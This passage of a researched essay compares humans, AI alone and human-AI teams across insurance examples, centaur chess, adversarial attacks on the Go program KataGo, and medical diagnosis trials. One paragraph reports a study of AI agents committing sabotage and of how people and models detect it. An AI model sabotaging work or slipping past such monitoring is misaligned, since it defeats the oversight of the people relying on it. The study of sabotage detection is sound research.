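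Clinicians in those four studies improved on their own scores but still fell short of the AI's, apparently because they couldn't tell well enough when to keep their own answers. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians contradicted by the AI kept between 85% and 91% of their correct answers, but also between 59% and 84% of their wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but that explanation is less likely given how often clinicians kept their correct answers.

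Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and no AI in them was more than 83% accurate, so they provide no direct evidence about a system that is right 99% of the time. Also, nobody can check the condition until they know the right answers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes this criticism of measures of synergy in general. The reviewer can learn from a good record that her overrides have helped in the past, but not whether to override the system on the current claim.

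### What a person can add besides choosing

These models mostly treat the person as a second opinion on a question that somebody else has set. People can contribute more than that.

The reviewer might know that a storm had closed the bridge where a claimant says his accident happened. Researchers call this a "broken leg" case, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a person will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. With *private information* like this, she can be right where the system is wrong and know to override it. If she had such facts about 3 of the 99% system's 10 errors and never intervened otherwise, accuracy would rise to 99.3%. The break-even factor of 24.75 wouldn't matter, because she would make no bad overrides. She could also type the fact into the system and let it reconsider, but the improvement would still depend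 on her.

Private information can even lead to the right answer in cases that both parties would get wrong alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that doctors should treat only if they are sufficiently sure of the diagnosis. The AI has the laboratory results and the doctor has seen the patient. Neither has enough evidence to justify treatment, but together they do. The 98% ceiling in the insurance example doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the final answer must come from one party or the other.

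In their model, whether a doctor can improve on the AI depends on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has. If the AI gets better at using the same pool of sources, this overlap stays about the same, so a smarter system doesn't automatically make the doctor's observations redundant, though giving it a camera in the consulting room might. The model also includes the common mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on test results the doctor has already considered. Doctors who make this mistake count the same evidence twice and become too sure of it. If they keep doing so as the AI improves, the AI alone eventually outperforms the doctor using it, even when the overlap is low. A doctor who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse by having more of it.

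Many questions also have more than two possible answers. Suppose that the reviewer and the system both estimate repair costs, that neither is too high or too low on average, and that her typical error is twice the system's. If their errors are independent, giving her estimate one-fifth of the weight in an average reduces the average squared error by 20% compared with using the system alone, and nobody has to know which estimate is wrong. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, giving her estimate any weight makes the result worse.

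On a long project, a person can improve on a stronger system by doing the steps it handles badly. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. The system is 99% reliable on nine of them and 50% reliable on the other, and a person is 80% reliable on each. Alone, the system completes 46% of projects and the person 11%. If the person does only the step where the system is weak, together they complete 73%. The person needs to know which kind of step the system handles badly, which is easier to learn than whether a particular answer is wrong.

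The evidence on dividing work is mixed and comes from short tasks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science. It did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. All the samples were small. In the deception task, the model would turn a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening and leave out the question of whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person who had divided the work herself might have kept that question.

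Choosing the question may matter more than any of this. The reviewer could notice that the company should be looking for a fraud ring instead of judging claims one at a time, but her accuracy on individual claims wouldn't reflect that contribution. There is little evidence on whether people have a lasting advantage in choosing questions, and a sufficiently capable system might well be better at it too.

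People may also catch failures in situations unlike anything in the system's training data, particularly when the error is obvious to an outsider. In a test on sabotage by AI agents, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. But unfamiliar situations are also where people know least about how far to trust the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a forecaster who doesn't know how accurate the AI's forecasts are. If she knew, she could use any new information in them to improve her own forecast. Without that knowledge, she is still sure to benefit, under mild conditions, when her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be good enough, and her own forecasts poor enough,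 to make up for the overlap. Human and language-model errors were positively correlated in the forecasting and social science data the paper examined. Asking the models to focus on what others might miss reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

### Why the most accurate assistant may not be the best one

How much a reviewer can add also depends on which errors the assistant makes. Suppose one assistant is 90% accurate and its errors look just like its correct answers. Another is 88% accurate, but 5 points of its 12% error rate come from claims with a foreign address, which the reviewer can recognize and handle perfectly. She reaches 93% with the second assistant but may do no better than 90% with the first.

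*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) found that the most accurate model didn't always produce the best team when a person could either accept a recommendation or do the task alone. It concluded that predictable behaviour may be worth a small loss of accuracy. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) gives an example from sorting pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects. People alone were 65.1% accurate. A standard model scored 69.9% alone and 69.1% with a person. A model trained to improve the team's result scored 65.0% alone, but 70.9% with a person.

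The gain is small, and the researchers simulated the people. They used a pilot study to estimate people's answers and confidence, then assumed that people follow their own judgment when confident and otherwise accept advice more often from an AI that tends to agree with them. They also stopped training each model at about human accuracy so that people could still contribute.

The same experiment shows how the advantage can disappear. The researchers combined two specialized models, one trained to agree with the simulated people where they were confident and the other to help where they weren't. The simulated people got their best score, 75.1%, with this combination, but it scored 82.6% without them.

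## What happened to human-computer teams in chess and Go?

Chess players have teamed up with computers in serious competition since 1998. They call a chess program an *engine* and a person who plays with its help a *centaur*. Some tournaments also let engines play by themselves, so the results give a rough idea of when centaurs stopped playing better than engines alone.

A year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov came up with "Advanced Chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He and Veselin Topalov tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998. The Independent reported that they won two games each and drew two. Kasparov won the tie-break, which they played at high speed without computers. A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format.

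Both players had a computer, so these matches couldn't show whether a grandmaster with an engine played better than the engine alone.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Freestyle chess made that comparison possible because entrants could use any engines, hardware and helpers, or let an engine play by itself. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events.

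Two Hydra machines, special-purpose chess computers with 16 and 32 processors, entered the first PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament. Neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). When four entrants remained, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

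Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. Steven Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one just under 1400, while some grandmasters in the field were about 1,000 points stronger. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind would be expected to score about one point in 300 games. Yet in the final the pair beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his helper, who was rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5 (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005).

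They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three ordinary computers and usually picked two or three promising moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They also knew which kinds of position each engine tended to evaluate incorrectly.

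One win decided the four-game final, and the other three games were draws. That is little evidence for the conclusion people often draw from this story, that a good method beats both expertise and computing power. Before the winning game, Stephen had played hundreds of practice games with its opening and had found a strong 16th move in an old correspondence game. When he played it, the pair had more time on their clock than at the start. Later they rejected the move that almost all their engines preferred, because another one fitted their plan better. They were certainly adding something to their engines, but one game isn't enough to tell how much centaurs in general were adding.

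### Engines catch up

Engines playing alone were soon competing for first place. In the third tournament, in 2006, an entrant who left the play to an engine tied for first in the main stage, but three copies of the engine Rybka, also playing alone, failed to get through the tie-breaks. According to *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006), a team led by Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won the final. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, played in and reported on many of these events.

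The same thing happened in 2007. A 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing by itself, finished first of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then came sixth in the final, which Rajlich won with his wife, Iweta, also a chess master.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to check 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Freestyle players chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. Many of the best computer results came from matches with longer time limits, so the comparison of error sizes is a little unfair to the freestyle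 players.

The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants all played one another. Nickel, who directed it, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 to 42.5. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of the 96 games between them.

That is a lead of about one point in every ten games, and it could be due to chance. If centaurs and engines had been equally good, the 37 decisive games would still have split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played White half the time and scored as well as they did with each colour, their share of the points would have been 54% instead of 56%.

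The centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting good openings and almost vanished when they got nothing out of the opening. They only managed an even score against Cryptic, a private engine with some of the most powerful hardware, winning four games, losing four and drawing 22.

People also lost points for their teams. One centaur missed a winning queen check because his engines rated it a draw. His opponent had seen a different engine, Komodo, analysing the check and realized that it was strong. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the move, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. The player had three and a half minutes, so he would have needed to trust the right engine. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), written by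 another participant, lists five games in which a blunder or software fault clearly changed the result. In three of them, somebody had entered the wrong move.

By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines was too small to detect. The organizers of the Freestyle Battle held another large tournament that year, and Molina, posting as Ozymandias, calculated the entrants' performance ratings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. An engine called Zor had a rating of 2600 after 20 games, and the two best centaurs who had played as many games had 2589 and 2588. Gaps of 11 or 12 points mean almost nothing over 20 games, especially when most of the games are draws.

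Two centaurs had the best performances by the end, but Molina called their lead over the best engines negligible. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion with Anderson, Cumnor and others, he wrote that he still believed a centaur played slightly better, but that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening libraries for engines, said in the same discussion that most wins had come from mistakes in those libraries or from games against the few weak entrants. These are the opinions of participants who were not neutral judges of centaurs. Molina had let an engine play 18 of the 20 games his table lists for him, and Zipproth competed with an engine and his own opening library. Molina had also corrected some results and playing modes by hand.

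### Correspondence chess: almost nobody wins

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. If people can still find something that an engine misses, they should have the best chance in this format.

Until a few years ago, people could still add to what chess engines found on their own. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, gives two examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one game, a published opening guide and the engines of the time favoured castling, which would have won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win, although the win was too many moves away for the engines to find. In a 2017 tournament, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared before play began, which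 seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards describes the move as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer.

After engines that evaluate positions with neural networks arrived, Edwards found it far harder to win. He took the world title in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Excluding that player's games, the draw rate was 97%.

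During the next final, one spectator predicted that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, added that a player might also withdraw. The final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded that the wins occurred only because one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title.

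By late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments were ending in draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). Nickel was organizing a trial of a new tie-break that gives the player with more material on the board more credit for a draw.

### Did the engines beat the teams?

At tournament speed, people probably stopped adding anything measurable to the best engines between 2014 and 2017. These dates rest on 96 games and a participant's ratings table, so they could easily be off by a few years. Even so, people could help engines play better for well over a decade after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Cotra expects a much shorter gap, about a year, between parity and supremacy in AI research, but the comparison is limited because chess engines didn't write better versions of themselves.

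These tournaments don't establish the further claim that centaurs now lose to engines. Centaurs as a group led in 2014 and were roughly level with engines in 2017. Cotra's claim in Planned Obsolescence that computers alone would crush the teams is about wins per dollar, which counts the cost of the human. The claim is also plausible for very fast games, because a centaur loses time operating the software and sometimes enters the wrong move.

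The correspondence results are draws, and a player can get a draw by copying a good engine. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so once both sides play nearly perfectly, neither a better engine nor a helpful human can raise the score. We can't tell from these draws whether the players added a little to their engines' play or nothing. ICCF finals have no engine-only entrants to compare the players with. By OpenAI's wording, an engine that draws every game against assisted humans has not outperformed them, even if the humans copied all its moves.

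Wins like Edwards's in 2017 show that a person could still sometimes beat a player who had strong engines. He won by choosing the type of position in advance and analysing it more thoroughly than his opponent's software had. He now thinks the main hope left is to build up small advantages by manoeuvring slowly in fixed pawn structures. He tried this in the world final and got a draw.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

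The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human, but research has shown that a human who knows its weakness can still beat it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

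The adversary beat KataGo without being a better all-round Go player, by exploiting the way KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. It leaves a small group for KataGo to encircle, then surrounds the encircling stones from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time and loses the whole loop. More thinking time didn't reliably prevent this. The adversary could win even when KataGo used 10 million "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches through possible continuations.

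A member of the research team, a strong amateur, then learned the trick. He convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs without using a computer during the games.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined this and other defences and found that new versions of the attack still worked. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added examples from that adversary to the training data. Another adversary, which created larger and differently shaped loops, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. The training had helped, since both rates were lower than those against the undefended program. Later versions may be even harder to beat.

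KataGo was therefore superior on average, by a huge margin, but not in the worst case. Let v(o) be its expected score against an opponent o, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. *Average-case superiority* means that v(o) averages more than one half over the opponents it normally meets. *Worst-case superiority* means that v(o) is more than one half against every opponent, including one who has studied the program to find its mistakes. A single effective strategy against KataGo was enough to show that it lacked worst-case superiority.

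OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which of these it requires. The amateur had no AI help during play, but his wins depended on a computer search that someone had run beforehand. If "assisted by AI" includes such preparation, a system has to withstand people who have had time to look for its flaws, and testers would have to specify how much access those people get. A system could easily outperform the smartest humans who meet it unprepared and still lose to a less gifted one who has learned how to exploit a flaw.

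The flaw also gives a human partner something useful to do. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that people can easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo. A human supervisor could let the program choose nearly every move and take over when a loop appeared, much as the insurance reviewer took over the claims with foreign addresses.

### Where the comparison with other work breaks down

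Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects doctors, lawyers and accountants to come under the same pressure within a decade. He may be right about the pressure, but chess is a poor guide to how soon it will arrive or what the eventual outcome will be.

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and every finished game has an undisputed result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each game. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract was well drafted, and the law may change in the meantime. AI has less feedback to learn from in such work, which could keep people useful for longer, but the lack of feedback also makes it harder to tell whether people still improve on what the AI would do alone.

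In chess, both players and their engines see every piece, so the human in a human-computer team can't contribute the kind of fact that a doctor gets from examining a patient. Human help might therefore stop improving the AI's results in chess well before it stops doing so in medicine, even if the AI were equally strong in both.

Most jobs also lack chess's upper limit on performance. No engine can do better than draw against a centaur who copies a perfect engine's moves. There may be no best possible drug or business plan, so a system working alone could keep increasing its lead over people who have older assistants or use them badly.

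The Go result matters most where somebody has a reason to look for the system's mistakes. Many fraudsters have a reason to look for mistakes in the AI a bank uses to detect fraud, and they can use AI to help them search. A company that uses AI to summarize its own meetings probably doesn't have such opponents.

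## What do controlled experiments find when people work with AI?

Controlled experiments make a fairer comparison than chess tournaments, which a centaur might win because of a faster computer. Researchers give everyone the same tasks and decide who gets the AI, usually at random. In hundreds of these experiments, people have done better on average with AI than without it, which is called augmentation. But in the few that also tested the AI by itself, there was no synergy: people using the AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

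### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

Both findings come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) that updates itself as new papers appear. AI agents do almost all the work, and its published figures are as of October 26, 2026.

The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper the system accepted, an agent collected the papers it cited and those that cited it, then did the same for any of these the system accepted. This produced 15,495 records. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full text of each and accepted 420.

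To qualify, a paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed and report an original experiment in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It also had to measure how well people performed with and without the AI. GPT-6 Astra extracted the average scores, their spread and the number of participants, which gave 1,955 comparisons between assisted and unassisted people. Only 171 of these, from 54 of the 451 experiments, also included a score for the AI alone.

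Some experiments measured accuracy, others speed or the quality of creative work. To combine them, the researchers converted each difference to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means one group scored about 5 points higher on average.

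Assisted people outperformed unassisted people by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But assisted people did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, with g = −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). On the test with a standard deviation of 10, that would be a loss of 3.5 points.

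Choosing the better of two scores after seeing both makes the baseline slightly too high, because the higher score may be partly due to luck. This matters only when the scores are close, so it probably explains only a small part of the loss.

The results also varied a great deal between experiments. Chance differences in who took part would explain only about 7% of the variation in the first comparison and 6% in the second. The average loss of 0.35 could combine synergy in some experiments with much larger losses in others, so it is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or company.

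Vaccaro and her colleagues compared experiments and found that AI raised people's scores more when it was better than they were at the task (p = 0.007). It was better mainly on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, while people and AI performed more alike on creation tasks, such as writing. When experiments divided the labour, for example by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, the pair did better relative to the human alone (p = 0.005) and to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). People also gained more when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002), and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less than other participants (p < 0.001).

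The p-values give the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the feature had no effect. Since the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. Experiments with divided labour may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so these results are hypotheses for future experiments to test.

### Did the agents read the papers correctly?

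The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, re-examine 30 random papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements about full papers arose because Claude could not access the text. Claude found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

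That is encouraging, but even with no errors in a sample of 30, almost one paper in ten could still contain errors. The audits also don't give a good estimate of how many suitable studies the agents missed, and models from two companies may make some of the same mistakes.

The main results did not depend on a few extreme experiments. Removing the 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone shrank the loss to −0.20, and removing 49 outliers among all 451 experiments lowered the gain over unassisted people from 0.53 to 0.45. Smaller experiments tended to show larger gains over unassisted people, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The comparison with the stronger party showed no clear sign of this problem (p = 0.098).

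### The stronger the AI, the harder it is to add anything

The same researchers had already found this pattern with older AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things. Assisted people did better than unassisted people (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The later figure of −0.35 doesn't show that the losses have grown, because the two intervals overlap widely and the analyses share almost no studies.

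The 2024 analysis also found that when the human was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the human alone by g = 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by g = 0.54.

One team of researchers found that people using AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and people using the AI 90%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on hotel reviews and 9 on birds.

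Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The break-even rule may also explain part of the result. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, and the weaker a person is compared with the AI, the more selective she has to be about overriding it.

Results also depended on the type of task. People working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and did better on creation tasks (g = 0.19). The creation result comes from only 34 comparisons, though, and could be due to chance.

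In the hotel review experiment, a classifier with 73% accuracy outperformed people who were using it. It therefore roughly met the same-system version of the claim about superintelligence on one narrow task. Beating ordinary people who use the same AI can be quite easy, so a single such result is weak evidence of anything like superintelligence.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran one of the best-known experiments that also tested the AI alone. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of the doctors could use their usual sources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. No one had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

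For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

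GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers had refined its instructions in advance, and it answered each case three times. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a wide interval from 2 to 30.

The trial left out one of a doctor's main advantages. Clinicians had already examined the patients, decided what was relevant and written it down, so the doctors in the trial had no information about the patients that the AI lacked. Those clinicians had also done a lot of the work behind the diagnoses the AI made alone. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that AI should diagnose patients without a doctor.

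GPT-4 seems to have helped more with decisions about what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial with 92 doctors, in which those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about managing patients.

### When the public asks for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people who knew much less about medicine. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being at home in one of ten medical situations. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some were given GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

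When the three models received the full written scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time, on average. People using any one of the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

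The 60-point gap in naming conditions may exaggerate the difference in ability. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants using the models listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison of actions doesn't have this problem, because each answer gave just one action.

Tests without human participants would have missed the failure. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. They also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results on the same scenarios.

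### Where the AI's advantage gets lost

Some of the loss in Bean and colleagues' study happened before the models gave any advice. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the user's first message left out important facts in 16 of them. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario.

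Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, roughly half or more of users did not put one in their answer. They had to work out which of the model's suggestions were right, and only 34% were, so stubbornness doesn't fully explain this. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Similarly, the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data kept most of their wrong answers when the AI contradicted them.

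The models' inconsistent advice was part of the problem. Two users described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. According to the paper, junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to accept wrong answers, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Shi and colleagues' participants also did much worse with AI on the items it got wrong.

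A person can ignore an AI's good advice on one case and accept its bad advice on the next. Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce the first mistake but increase the second, and telling her to trust it less would do the opposite.

People can also count the same evidence twice by treating the AI's answer as independent of their own when it isn't. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) told a customised GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A doctor who took its agreement as a second opinion would have been counting part of her own opinion twice. The researchers didn't measure whether doctors made this mistake, and the evidence that it lowers scores is weaker than for the other causes.

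None of this fully explains why doctors with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone in Goh and colleagues' trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations. The doctors may have given the model poor instructions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions.

### Who and what the experiments leave out

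OpenAI's definition refers to the smartest humans, but few of these experiments tested such people. Many used crowdworkers, students or members of the public. Goh and colleagues' participants were qualified doctors, but almost half were still in training and the median time in practice was three years. We therefore can't infer from the averages how the best experts do with the strongest models.

Most participants also had little practice with AI. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 16 of the 25 doctors who received GPT-4 used such models less than once a month, including 5 who had never used one. The 9 who used them more often seemed to gain about 5 points from GPT-4 compared with similarly experienced doctors without it, while the others gained nothing. But the groups were far too small to show that experience caused the difference.

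The AI tested in these experiments is usually out of date by the time the results appear. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' study used GPT-4 in 2023. Bean and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, but they tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced with newer models. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly warn about the 2024 meta-analysis, whose experiments mostly predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, but it excludes preprints, so it also lags behind the newest systems. GPT-6 Astra, which read the papers for the 2026 analysis, is far more capable than the models in these medical trials.

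Newer models could change the result in either direction. They leave people fewer errors to correct, and the 2024 analysis found losses where the AI was stronger. But a better model might prompt users for facts they left out and explain its answers in a way that helps them spot mistakes.

Finally, 12% of the experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone, and they may not be typical. Researchers can include that comparison only if the AI can do the whole task by itself. Human help is more likely to be essential for tasks it can't do alone, such as those where somebody has to examine a patient or negotiate with a client. An average that leaves out those tasks probably understates how useful people are at work.

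### Could training and better interfaces remove the loss?

The experiments may show only that people do badly with an unfamiliar tool. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice and completed about 30 tasks without finding out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants received the correct answers as they went along.

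Results tended to be better in conditions with this feedback. Compared with the better of the human and the AI alone, people working with AI averaged g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was tentative. The evidence was stronger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help only if people can find out when it was misleading, which could be why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations.

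The positive figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could be due to something else about the studies that gave feedback. An experiment that randomly assigned feedback would be much more convincing.

Everett and colleagues tested a better interface, using the same format and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial. Seventy doctors pasted each complete case into a customised GPT-4, so they could not leave out facts. The model produced its own diagnoses and commented on where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while others had to give their own first.

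The table gives median scores for Goh and colleagues' trial and average scores for Everett and colleagues' trial.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: ordinary chatbot | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues: doctor answers first | 75% | 87–90% | 82% |
| Everett and colleagues: AI answers first | 75% | 87–90% | 85% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's score on its own as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Either way, the doctors gained much more from the AI than doctors did in the earlier trial, and they scored within 2 to 8 points of it. For doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The redesign may not explain all of the larger gain, because these doctors also had more experience with generative AI, and a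 member of the research team showed them what to do and stayed to help.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the assisted doctors and the AI alone. The AI alone may still be better, since its average was the highest and the researchers had only 30 answers from it. The trial is good evidence that a better interface can remove much of the loss, but it doesn't show that the assisted doctors did better than the AI alone.

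The same doubt applies to training. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual answers, people learned to agree more with a better-performing AI as long as they had useful signals about its reliability. Learning to defer can at most make someone perform as well as the AI. To do better, people need accurate feedback on cases where they disagree with it, and many jobs provide little of that. A doctor who overrides the AI and sends a patient home may never find out whether that was the right decision.

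## How do the best experts with AI compare with AI alone today?

The controlled experiments mostly tested ordinary people with older models. Since late 2025, newer AI systems have competed against champion debaters, leading forecasters and skilled hackers, and mathematicians have used them on famous unsolved problems. Most of these results compare AI with unassisted experts, or assisted experts with unassisted ones. Only a comparison of AI alone with assisted experts directly tests whether AI meets OpenAI's definition. The closest examples so far are a forecasting tournament and a disputed race to solve a mathematics problem.

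### A prediction that people would keep up

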